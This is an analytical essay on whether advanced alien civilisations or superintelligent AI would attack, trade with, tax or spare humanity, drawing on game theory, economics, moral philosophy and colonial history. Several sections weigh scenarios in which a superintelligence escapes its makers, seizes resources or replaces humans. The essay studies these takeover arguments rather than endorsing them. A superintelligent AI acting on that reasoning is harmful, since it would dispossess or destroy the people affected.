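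The formula probably overstates the danger to the attacker. It assumes that every failure leads to punishment, although Korhonen accepts that survivors might be unable or unwilling to strike back. If that were true of half of them, the chance of punishment would fall from 18.5% to about 9%. The formula also multiplies the probabilities of the four conditions, which assumes that they are independent. An attacker with excellent intelligence would probably do well on all four, and if the conditions were always met or missed together, 95% confidence in each would leave only a 5% chance of punishment.

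A more basic difficulty is that a civilisation must weigh the risk of attacking against the risk of waiting. If it expects a 30% chance of destruction if it does nothing, it may accept an 18.5% risk from attacking. Some American planners reasoned this way during the Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war before the Soviet Union had a large thermonuclear arsenal, because they thought a later war would be worse. Korhonen attributes much of the resistance to such plans to fear of retaliation, but he also mentions moral and political objections, which aliens might not share.

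### An agent with nothing to fear

This argument applies only to attackers that have to fear retaliation. Korhonen assumes that a civilisation without that fear has little need to destroy anyone, because attacking a victim that could never become a threat would use up resources without making the attacker any safer. His reassurance about METI depends on this assumption, since the risk of retaliation gives only civilisations that we might one day hurt a reason to hesitate.

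The assumption is convincing if safety is the only motive. In general, an attack pays if

gain > cost of the attack + (chance of punishment × loss from punishment).

For an invulnerable agent, the last term and the gain in safety are both zero. But it may gain other things by attacking, and even a small benefit can justify an attack that takes almost no resources.

| Reason for harming us | If we are harmless | If we could retaliate |
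|---|---|---|
| Fear of a future rival | The reason disappears | The attacker weighs the risk of striking against the risk of waiting |
| Desire for energy or territory | The reason remains, and taking them is easier | Retaliation raises the price |
| Hatred or religious duty | The reason remains | The attacker may accept the losses |
| None, because the harm is a side effect | The harm can still happen | The threat works only if the agent notices it |

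On resources, Korhonen argues that a civilisation able to live aboard starships must already recycle nearly everything it uses. Like the argument that Earth has nothing worth shipping home, this is stronger against the idea of raiders than against the idea of an expanding civilisation. He excludes xenophobia, accidents and carelessness from his analysis, and admits it is almost as plausible that aliens would consider eliminating "inferior" species a sacred duty.

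He also argues that our survival is evidence against hostile civilisations. One that was a billion years old would have had time to leave automatic sentinels in most planetary systems, and it would have been foolish to wait until humans had developed technology before attacking. Like the lack of visible expanders, this is evidence about how common such civilisations are, but it is little evidence about how one would behave.

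Korhonen's assumption therefore removes only one row of the table. A third party strong enough to punish an agent might restrain it, even if the agent is safe from its victims and wants something they have.

### What one neighbour would suggest about others

Jebari and Asker argue that discovering a nearby civilisation should make us expect such third parties. Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose there is a 99% chance that civilisations are rare and a 1% chance that they are common. Our chance of having a neighbour within 100 light years is 1 in 10,000 if they are rare and 1 in 2 if they are common. A neighbour is then 5,000 times as likely if civilisations are common, so finding one raises the odds that they are common from 1:99 to about 50:1, a probability of 98%.

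Contact would then be a game with more than two players. If the galaxy is full of civilisations and both we and our neighbour have survived, something may be stopping the others from attacking. Jebari and Asker conclude that each side could then assume the other was unlikely to attack, and so avoid the Hobbesian trap.

One possible mechanism for restraint is a power that punishes aggressors, and *Dark Forest Theory* calculates how reliable it would have to be. If strikes succeed with probability q, waiting is better than striking, whatever the other side does, when the power destroys aggressors with a probability of at least q². An attacker already runs a risk of (1 − q)q from its victim's reply, and adding q² brings the total to q, which is the greatest risk of waiting. The power would have to destroy 81% of aggressors if strikes succeed 90% of the time, but only 9% if they succeed 30% of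 the time.

Other explanations are much less comforting. The civilisations may have survived because they hide, because most of them are too weak to attack, or because nobody has noticed them yet. Any of these would explain why we and our neighbour are still alive, but being unnoticed protects a civilisation only until someone notices it. The neighbour could also be one settlement of a single expanding civilisation, in which case finding it would suggest many more settlements under the same control, and no independent witnesses.

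### Choosing without knowing who else is there

If unseen civilisations matter, an agent that has found a neighbour must decide what to do without knowing everyone who might be involved. Harvey Dam, a computer scientist, studies this situation in *First Attack, Final Offensive*. The agent can strike its neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither. An unseen third party may attack the agent, help it or attack the neighbour, and may do so in response to the agent's choice. Dam examined 16 earlier treatments of the problem, and ten of them assume that all the parties are known.

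His main example is the one most favourable to striking, in which the neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack at every step after the first. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99% of the time and the agent's strikes succeed 90% of the time. Over three steps, with no third party, the agent's chances of being alive are:

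| Choice | Start of step 1 | Start of step 2 | Start of step 3 | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

If the agent does neither, it survives the aggressor's first attack only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of the time. If it strikes at once, it will probably destroy the aggressor before the aggressor can attack. Striking is better by about 0.72 steps.

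An unseen agent could reverse this. In the worst case for striking, it destroys the aggressor in the first step whatever happens, then attacks our agent if it has struck and protects it if it has not. Striking now gives about 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 steps, while doing neither gives about 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, an advantage of 0.9 steps for holding back. If w is the chance that this happens, striking remains better as long as

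(1 − w) × 0.722 > w × 0.9,

which means that w must be below 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445. At a 40% chance, striking is still slightly better, and at 50% it is worse.

With six steps after the first, the threshold falls to 0.398, and with 200 it falls to 0.039. The steep drop comes from the possibility of an almost perfect protector, which can add more to the agent's expected survival over a longer period. If nobody will help, the threshold stays close to 0.47 over all three periods. The threshold rises if replies are slow. Over six later steps, it is 0.768 when no unseen agent can reply before the fifth. Distance between the stars would make most replies slow, but an agent can't rule out that it has missed someone nearby.

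Dam writes that the results "recommend no course", so they favour neither striking nor restraint. A similar limit applies to peace with a known partner that always returns a collaboration. Collaborating over 60 later steps is sure to remain better than neither collaborating nor striking only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is at most 0.459. Above a threshold, a choice may still be right, but some beliefs about the unseen agents would favour a different one. For example, someone who was 60% sure that a third party would act, and expected it to protect whoever struck the aggressor, should still strike.

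Korhonen treated witnesses only as a danger to the attacker. Dam shows that a strike can also make the attacker safer, even when the neighbour it hits would never have attacked. In one example, a strong hunter has found our agent and will attack if that is the best use of its only shot. Striking the neighbour reveals the agent to a weak second hunter, which attacks first. That attack succeeds only a tenth of the time, but it makes the agent a slightly less reliable target, so the strong hunter chooses another. The agent can expect to survive for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. The example is contrived, but it shows that the presence of many unseen civilisations doesn't automatically make aggression a mistake.

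### Whether similarity encourages cooperation

Each side might also be more willing to cooperate if it expected the other to think as it does. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma in which, for example, each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both confront. If only one confronts, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Confronting scores higher whatever the other side does. But if there is a probability p that both will make the same choice, the expected score is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for confronting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

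In a simulation of 100,000 games between humans and aliens with random payoffs, humans did best on average when the aliens were certain that both sides would make the same choice and the humans assumed a 50% chance of it. One resulting recommendation is to fill messages to aliens with simple images of sameness and leave out human goals, biology and history, which might draw attention to differences.

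The result supports cooperation less than it seems to. Assuming a 50% chance of similarity means treating the other side's choice as a coin toss, and a 50% chance is too low to justify cooperating in any prisoner's dilemma. Humans who followed the advice would confront aliens who trusted them. Aliens could make the same calculation and send similar messages to lower our guard.

The calculation also depends on how the two civilisations are similar. If they reason so alike that each one's choice is good evidence of the other's, each can reasonably expect the other to choose as it does. But if they merely look alike and decide independently, one side's cooperation does nothing to make the other cooperate, and each still does better by confronting. The recipient can't tell which case applies from a picture of two identical shapes.

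### Trade between very unequal parties

Even an agent that nobody can punish or reassure might leave us alone because we are useful to it. Steven Firth makes a similar argument in a paper summarised in Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*. He thinks the Hobbesian trap comes from looking only at what could go wrong, and that both sides would do better to consider what they could gain from cooperation and shared knowledge.

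Korhonen argues that comparative advantage should hold even between civilisations at immensely different levels of development, so a far superior civilisation could gain from trading with us even if it were better than we are at everything. Both parties can gain because the benefits of trade depend on how much of one product each has to give up to make another.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* has an example with a person and an AI that both want hamburgers and cat videos. The table gives the energy each needs to make one of each.

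| | Hamburger | Cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the person at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos. But a video takes the AI as much energy as four hamburgers, and takes the person only as much as one. Both therefore gain if the person makes videos and trades them for the AI's hamburgers at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video. At a rate of two, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

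The principle of comparative advantage doesn't determine who gets most of the benefit, as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out. If the price falls to just over one hamburger, nearly all of the gain goes to the AI. Each party does at least as well as it would alone, but that may not be enough to live on if someone else controls most of the land and energy.

The two sides also have to be able to make a deal. People often argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. She says they could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and chasing away other insects, and estimates that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, less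 than a human cleaner would charge. An AI could talk to us, so she thinks the comparison fails, although she concedes that humans might eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

Her reply is weaker for aliens, since Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt that signals between stars would ever amount to communication. Even when both sides understand each other, the benefit of a deal has to exceed the effort of negotiating it. The AI in the example saves 10 joules per video, so it has no reason to negotiate with a slow human if doing so takes 11 joules.

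### When taking is cheaper than trading

The hamburger example also shows how trade can fail to protect the weaker side. The person uses 10,000 joules to make a video, and the AI could make 500 videos with that energy. Buying one video saves the AI 10 joules, while taking the energy gains it 10,000, so the AI gains more from theft unless carrying it out takes more than 9,990 joules. Comparative advantage still holds here, but it compares trade only with leaving each other alone, not with theft.

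The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection about superintelligent AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answering people who expect such systems to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only a tiny fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay.

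Yudkowsky then considers whether humanity could buy the sunlight. People would have to use $77 worth of it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce itself, which he thinks would be odd. Comparative advantage assumes that the workers on both sides go on existing whatever happens. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but for many owners their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and some horses were sent to glue factories.

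*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with the conclusion but gives a different reason. The theory assumes that each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. Horses never had that choice, so the theory does not apply to them. A conqueror would still want an efficient division of labour, but whether the conquered benefit depends on what the conqueror wants. If people were better than a superintelligence at using sunlight, the superintelligence could probably force them to work.

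Other replies dispute how far the horse comparison applies. In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter argues that if AI is a perfect substitute for humans and cheaper to run, it would make sense to divert the resources that keep people alive to more AI. Another answers that this is "a very big if", because being better at a narrowly defined job isn't the same as being a perfect substitute. That may be right, but even if humans are irreplaceable, what we produce must also be worth more to the stronger side than our land and upkeep.

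Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to the comparison with Arnault. One noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and another that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. A superintelligence might likewise care about us a little, and that could be enough if sparing us takes so little of its resources. Another commenter replied that a little care isn't always enough, since the AI might also have to protect Earth's air and climate from its own industry. Yudkowsky, however, claims only that the size of the solar system won't save us if the AI has no interest in our survival. The objection that it might have some interest doesn't contradict that.

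Another reader suggested that an AI might spare us to protect its reputation. If it expected to meet other superintelligences, and possibly trade with them, killing its makers could show them that it betrays those who help it. Keeping humans alive would take few resources and make it look trustworthy. A critic answered that other AIs would think of humans as rocks, which can't be betrayed because they can't negotiate. The reputation argument works only if other AIs care how an agent treats the weak, or see it as a clue to how the agent will treat them.

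### Why a thief might leave something behind

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, accepts that a superintelligence may be strong enough to take whatever it wants, but argues that it might choose not to take everything. People who lose all they produce have little reason to produce more, so a patient thief gains more by taking a regular share, like a ruler who collects taxes.

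Let S be what the agent gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period after that, and T what it gets in every period by taxing. With δ as the value it places on the next period relative to this one, taxing is at least as good when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose the agent can take either 100 units this year and 10 in each later year, or 40 every year. The condition is then δ × 90 ≥ 60, so the agent will tax us if it values next year's income at least two thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also notes that competition between superintelligences could keep the share down if people could move from one to another. This would help little if the nearest alternative ruler were in another star system.

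Thompson assumes that theft lowers the agent's later income, but that isn't so if the agent can replace us. Suppose that, for a one-off cost of 200 units, it could seize our land and run it with its own machines, producing 80 units a year instead of collecting 40 in tax. The extra 40 a year would cover the cost in five years. The agent's patience protected us in Thompson's example, but here it makes replacement more attractive. Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence would have better uses for its attention than the work people do. But it could build simpler machines for that work, and it would still gain by replacing us if they used the land and energy better than we did.

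Surviving as a source of taxes might also be grim. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education when that raises output. This is a reason to expect the agent to keep its workers alive, but not to treat people well if it can't use them.

His last case is an agent that has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on and offer to make more if the agent paid in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. If trade is worth 10 units to the agent and ignoring us is worth 6, it will pay in advance as long as it values the later delivery at no less than 60% of its full worth.

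The idea comes from trade between producers and travelling middlemen in west central Africa before colonial rule, which Leeson (2007) studied in *Trading with Bandits*. The middlemen were generally stronger, and no government stopped them from robbing the producers. According to *African Political Economy*, the middlemen collected goods for European exporters on the Angolan coast between about 1850 and 1910. The producers made trade possible by selling on credit terms that made plunder less worthwhile, and they charged the middlemen tribute to cover the risk of dealing with them.

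A weaker side that couldn't win a fight can still have leverage by withholding future work, but only if the stronger side wants something it can neither make for itself nor force people to make. A distant alien civilisation might want new art or answers to questions about human life, which it couldn't get by destroying us. But an agent that wanted the Sun's energy would lose nothing if we stopped work.

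## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

An agent that had no use for us and nothing to fear from us might still leave us alone because it thought killing us was wrong. Many people expect this of advanced aliens. In *Aliens*, the social scientist Peter Turchin describes the Soviet science fiction he grew up with. Any civilisation in it that could travel between the stars had also advanced ethically, and so had reached communism. In the Western counterpart he mentions, every advanced society is democratic, capitalist and just as kind. Philosophers have a better argument for the same hope that doesn't depend on politics.

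### How reasoning might widen concern

The argument that greater intelligence brings better values starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, much as claims in arithmetic are. If that view is right, a mind that reasons far better than ours should know more about right and wrong than we do. If it also acts on what it knows, it should treat us at least as well as we deserve.

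In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer described how reasoning could widen moral concern. Humans evolved to care about their relatives and partners who return favours, and they also evolved the ability to reason. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. "I should have more because I am me" convinces nobody else, so they look for reasons that others could accept. If my neighbour's pain matters because it hurts, a stranger's pain matters for the same reason. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on may travel further than they meant to. He thinks the circle should eventually include every being that can suffer. Nothing in this argument is specific to humans, so it should also apply to any species that reasons in groups.

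One objection is that evolution can explain our moral beliefs whether or not any of them are true. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered it in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argued that evolution easily explains why parents love their children, but not why anyone believes that a stranger's good counts as much as their own, since people who acted on that belief would tend to leave fewer descendants. They concluded that people reach this belief by reasoning.

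Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that three rival moral traditions, based on Kant, on agreements between people and on good consequences, lead to the same principles once philosophers have repaired them. He also predicted that people would mostly agree about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, shared the same concepts, thought carefully and were free of distorting influences. Parfit was writing about humans, but a civilisation a million years old would have had far longer to meet those conditions.

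*Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* applies the idea to aliens. It suggests that the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, may be as universal as the theory of relativity. It also suggests that asking aliens whether one should tell the truth, keep promises and be just would be more revealing than checking whether they know the value of pi.

The comparison with relativity has a weakness, because engineers who get physics wrong find out when their spacecraft miss their targets, but a civilisation that mistreats outsiders may never suffer for it. Honesty and promise-keeping are useful wherever individuals work together, so aliens could well value them even if moral realism is false. But they are useful only between partners. The Golden Rule doesn't settle who counts as "others" either, and many people who sincerely believe in it eat animals.

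Human history seems to offer some evidence for moral progress. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people have become less violent and more reasonable, which might lead us to expect even better of older civilisations. Turchin accepts that the chance of dying by violence has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years, but he disputes the explanation. He argues that people learned to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which suppressed violence inside them. Wars between the groups grew bigger but killed a smaller share of the population. If a band of 100 people loses one member a year to violence, and a state of 100 million loses 100,000, the state's rate is ten times lower although far more people die. So the decline is mostly evidence about how people treat members of their own society. Turchin adds that most people are reluctant to kill other humans and find it easier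 once they have persuaded themselves that the victims aren't really human. Aliens wouldn't have to persuade themselves that humans are a different kind of being, so they might not feel that reluctance towards us.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even if advanced minds all discovered the same moral truths, they might not act on them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known statement of this doubt. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so two agents with the same knowledge could still want different things. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

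The philosophical argument behind the thesis usually comes from David Hume. Beliefs describe the world, and desires determine what someone will try to change about it. Reasoning can correct beliefs and find better ways to satisfy desires, but a belief motivates someone only if it connects with something they already want. Better reasoning therefore can't produce a new final goal from nothing. Hume wrote in 1739 that it isn't contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". On this view, a superior agent could know that killing us was wrong without being motivated to spare us.

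Many philosophers reject Hume's account. Some are internalists, who think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some motivation not to do it. Bostrom pointed out that his thesis could still hold if they are right, because a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh the moral motive. Many people, for example, think they should give more to charity but don't. Leonard Dung argued in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that even realism and internalism together don't guarantee that a superintelligence would be moral. Internalism connects motivation with moral judgement, so it doesn't apply to an agent that never makes moral judgements.

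Parfit argued against the Humean view by imagining a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has made no mistake about the facts, yet his preference looks irrational, which suggests that some goals are themselves irrational. This seems right to many people, but it gives little protection against a dangerous agent, because a man with such a preference could still be a brilliant general.

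Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argued that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will outdo humans at everything is about general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. But the claim that such machines could have any goal treats intelligence as only skill at reaching goals. An agent with general intelligence could reflect on its aims and drop the foolish ones. Wolfhart Totschnig argued similarly in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that an agent's final goals may change as it understands the world better. For example, someone who has devoted their life to a god may need a new purpose if they stop believing.

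These objections give us good reason to doubt that a superior agent would pursue one fixed and silly goal for ever, but much weaker reason to expect it to become kind. An agent that reconsiders its goals has to judge them by some standard, and if that standard comes from its present desires, reflection may only make those desires more consistent. A conqueror who reflected on his life, for example, might conclude that he had been too merciful. To predict that reflection leads towards concern for others, we would need to return to moral realism and assume that recognising moral truths motivates an agent to act on them.

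The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which are common. It would still be true if 99% of civilisations were kind. How often power and kindness go together depends on where minds get their goals, which is probably evolution for aliens and mostly training for AI. Minds may differ less in their means than in their ultimate goals. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that alien civilisations would share the instrumental goals of survival and acquiring resources, whatever they ultimately wanted. But these shared goals are part of the reason to worry about them.

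### Cooperation between minds that reason alike

Agents with quite different values might still cooperate because they think in the same way. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. Suppose two perfect reasoners face the same prisoner's dilemma, and each knows that the other is a perfect reasoner. There can be only one right answer, and both will find it, so they will either both cooperate or both confront. Each prefers the first outcome, so the right answer is to cooperate, even if neither cares about the other.

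Hofstadter tested the idea on 20 of his friends, many of them scientists. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their games with all 19 others. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Instead, 14 people defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Clever people who knew a good deal about game theory mostly failed to be superrational. The test was small, though, and the players had no particular reason to think they all reasoned alike.

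Caspar Oesterheld took the idea much further in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He argued that if the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who make decisions much as we do but want different things. We will never meet most of them, but if we decide to give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they are deciding to give some weight to ours. Everyone could then do better than if each pursued only their own aims.

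A simple formula shows when this reasoning favours generosity. Suppose helping another agent costs me *c*, and its help would be worth *b* to me. Let *d* be the amount by which my helping raises the probability, in my eyes, that it helps too. Then helping is better when

d × b > c.

If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, I should help as long as *d* is more than a third. If the two of us decide independently, *d* is zero and I should keep my resources.

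This works only if both agents reason similarly enough for *d* to be large, and both realise it. Each must also know roughly what the other wants, which is difficult for civilisations that have never met. Most controversially, they must treat their own choices as evidence of what the other will do. Causal decision theorists think this is a mistake, because my choice doesn't affect what a distant stranger does, and I am better off keeping my resources whatever the stranger does. Evidential decision theorists reply that people who reason my way tend to end up richer when they cooperate. Philosophers have argued about similar cases since the 1960s without agreeing, and nobody knows which view an alien civilisation would hold.

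The formula also shows why weak parties may gain little. Suppose a superior agent would lose 100 units by leaving the solar system alone, and the most humanity could ever do for it is worth 1. It would leave the solar system alone only if *d* were above 100, but *d* can't be more than 1, however alike we are.

Oesterheld noted that help needn't come back from the agent who receives it. A could help B, B could help C, and C could help A. So a superior agent might spare us in the hope that agents stronger still would spare it. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by sparing a weaker civilisation, gains 1,000 by being spared, and thinks it has a 1% chance of being the weaker side in an encounter. On average, a policy of mercy loses it 0.99 × 1 and gains it *d* × 0.01 × 1,000, or 10*d*, where *d* measures the similarity between strong agents. Mercy is better if *d* is above about 0.1, so even a modest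 similarity would be enough.

This is probably the most promising way for superrationality to protect us, but it depends on the superior agent believing that someone stronger might exist. An agent certain that it is the strongest would gain nothing from sparing others on these grounds. The agent might also define "the weak" too narrowly to include us. It could decide to spare only civilisations that can travel between the stars, since their treatment resembles its own possible fate.

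### How a benevolent agent could harm us

Even if the optimists are right that advanced minds care about everyone impartially, we could still be in danger. Baum and colleagues distinguish between a selfish civilisation, which values only its own lives or welfare for their own sake, and a universalist one, which values the same things equally wherever they occur. A universalist civilisation has no bias for or against humans, and it might find that it could create more of what it values without us.

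Suppose human civilisation produces 10 units of happiness, the aliens could produce 30 with our resources, and destroying us would cause suffering worth 5. Universalists who care only about the total would replace us, because 30 is more than 10 + 5. If they could produce only 12 units, they would leave us alone, whereas a selfish civilisation would take our resources in both cases if it easily could. Universalism therefore makes us safer in this example, but only while we are reasonably good at producing what the aliens value.

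In *Universalist Ethics in Extraterrestrial Encounter*, Baum explored how such meetings might go. In *The Ethics of Outer Space* (2016), he compared several things a civilisation might value. The table combines his cases with those in the joint paper and adds a possible reason for restraint in each.

| What the civilisation values everywhere | Why it might destroy us | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
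| Happiness or satisfied preferences | Its own members may be capable of much more of either | Helping us may add more than replacing us |
| Flourishing ecosystems | Humans damage Earth's | Humans could one day carry ecosystems to lifeless planets |
| Undisturbed lifeless worlds | Life spoils them | We have disturbed very few so far |
| The number or variety of civilisations | We may destroy others as we expand | Destroying us would remove one |

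The first row resembles a judgement many people make about animals. Baum notes that someone who values all species' happiness equally would usually save a human before a chicken, because a human life is longer and richer. Aliens could reason the same way about themselves and us.

In the last row, the motive is to protect others. Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens who saw how quickly humans have spread and how many species they have wiped out might doubt that we would ever change. They would have reason to act early, since a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it expands. They might notice us through the changing composition of Earth's atmosphere. The paper therefore advises against sending messages that reveal environmental damage, but also against denying it, in case the aliens already know about it and realise we are lying.

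These cases include both hostility and harm by indifference. Aliens who wanted our resources for happier beings would succeed even if we all escaped unhurt, so our deaths would be a side effect, although "indifference" doesn't quite fit aliens who had considered our suffering and regretted it. Aliens who wanted to protect other civilisations from us would fail if we escaped, so they would be fully hostile, though for unselfish reasons.

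Universalists could also conclude that they should sacrifice themselves. Baum imagines humans who value happiness and learn that the aliens are capable of far more of it, while the aliens value ecosystems and decide that humans are better at looking after ecosystems. Each civilisation would want to make room for the other, and the two might race to destroy themselves first. He admits that this sounds absurd, but says it follows from familiar ethical views and is only a large case of sacrifice for the greater good.

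Not every ethical view permits killing a population to replace it with a happier one. Someone who believes in rights would forbid it. Someone who thinks that ethics concerns only those who exist, or will exist anyway, would add that the happier beings lose nothing if nobody creates them. Moral convergence would therefore protect us only if minds converged on a morality with limits of this kind. Singer's own view is a form of utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on welfare, so if all minds agreed with him, our fate might depend on Baum's sums. Parfit's combined theory looks safer for us because it forbids acts that no principle could justify to everyone affected, and we would have good grounds to object.

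Even a civilisation that refused to kill could take away much of what people value. Turchin uses the word "ethnocide" for the more or less complete replacement of one culture by another, which he points out doesn't require genocide. He imagines aliens who hold all life sacred but find some of our customs repugnant. They might be shocked that so many people are poor and impose a severe redistribution of income worldwide. At worst, he thinks, they might be so appalled by how we manage the planet that they suddenly cut the human population to 500 million, about 94% below today's level. Aliens who objected to killing would have to do that by limiting births.

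Some of these reforms might be improvements. A world without extreme poverty would be better for most people, and if the aliens understood ethics better than we do, they might be right about customs we would fight to keep. But we would have little control over the reforms. People who lost their religions, languages and governments to well-meaning strangers could reasonably consider that a harm, even if everyone lived longer afterwards. Better values would prevent this only if they included respect for people's choices, even mistaken ones.

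### Guesses about what aliens would do with the universe

Nate Soares, who worked with Benson-Tilsen on the model of "cheap lunches", has published rough probabilities for how good various futures would be. For a future in which humanity never builds superintelligence, he gave evolved aliens a 50% chance of ending up in control of our part of the universe, AI that had escaped its alien makers 30%, and humans 20%. His overall estimates, converted from odds, were as follows.

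| Outcome | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Falls short of that, but far better than life today | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as a universe full of fairly happy people | 21% |
| Conscious "meh" | Less good, but no worse than an empty universe | 15% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 42% |
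| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Below 0.5% |

In these figures, outcomes that are "pretty good" or better add up to 39%. If escaped AI contributes almost none of that, as Soares's pessimism about such systems suggests, the aliens' own chance of a result at least that good must be between about 40% and 80%, depending on how well the humans do. The aliens' chance of producing something worse than an empty universe can't be much above 6%. Soares called his numbers unstable and off the cuff, and they are judgements, since nobody has observed an alien species.

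A good future by this standard needn't contain any humans. Soares tentatively guessed that most aliens would not be happy to find us. He expected many to trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and fewer to be friendly. He thought human sympathy had grown so wide because our ancestors depended on people outside their families, couldn't calculate exactly which favours would benefit them, and developed too quickly for natural selection to remove the excess kindness. Species with a different history might lack such wide sympathy.

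Soares accepts Singer's claim that the human circle of concern has widened, and expects our descendants to treat even weak and unfriendly aliens well. But he thinks humans have been developing values that were already in them, not discovering values that every mind would find. Both explanations fit the human record equally well, but they lead to very different predictions about aliens.

Commenters disagreed about both what the probabilities meant and how high they should be. One asked whose idea of value the estimates used, and was told that readers should use their own. In a related debate, one participant argued that we know too little to say whether a civilisation descended from humans would create more value than one descended from aliens. Another found this implausible and said that he could at least try to steer the human future towards the best outcomes, but had no influence over aliens.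 His reply gives a reason to work on the human future, but it isn't evidence that aliens would have worse values.

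## What human history shows about strong and weak societies

In a 2010 television documentary, Stephen Hawking compared a visit from aliens to the arrival of Columbus, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans". He thought human behaviour was a warning of what other intelligent species could be like (Heussner, *Stephen Hawking*, ABC News, 2010). He repeated the comparison in another documentary in 2016 (*Stephen Hawking*, National Geographic, 2018).

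Thirty years before Hawking's warning, Sagan (1980) suggested in *Cosmos* that such fears may be "merely a projection of our own backwardness" and of guilt about the peoples we have conquered. He thought that a civilisation old enough to visit us had probably learned to live with others, which is the survival filter argument again. But he also compared a peaceful contact in Alaska with the destruction of the Aztecs, and asked which a meeting with aliens would resemble.

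Other writers distrust such comparisons, whether they support fear or hope. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* traces the fearful view to popular accounts of colonial conquest, and the hopeful view to the idea that all societies progress from violence to enlightenment, which social scientists held in the nineteenth century but have since abandoned. According to *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022), the Billingham report, an early study of how society might react to a detection, had already warned against historical analogies. In *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning asked whether past contacts are data about how humans behave or only illustrations that add rhetorical force. Past contacts are more useful as data if we ask what the stronger side wanted and how the weaker side came to harm.

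### The Americas after 1492

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that the population of the Americas fell by 90%, from about 60.5 million before Columbus to about 6 million in 1600. The starting figure is uncertain because nobody took a census until decades after the conquest. Historians work backwards from tribute lists, baptisms and the remains of houses, and their estimates for the island of Hispaniola alone run from 60,000 to 8 million. Livi Bacci (2005), in *La catastrofe non era un destino*, prefers a starting total of 30 or 40 million, falling to fewer than 10 million, which is still a loss of at least two thirds.

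Koch and colleagues attribute the collapse to European epidemics, which often spread ahead of the explorers. Livi Bacci thinks this explanation is too simple. In *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (2006), he points out that the conquerors, officials and missionaries who watched the collapse mentioned disease, but also blamed forced labour, overwork, war and the break-up of communities. Waizbort tries to combine the two accounts, treating epidemics as the "distant" cause and Spanish violence and the destruction of people's livelihoods as the "near" causes.

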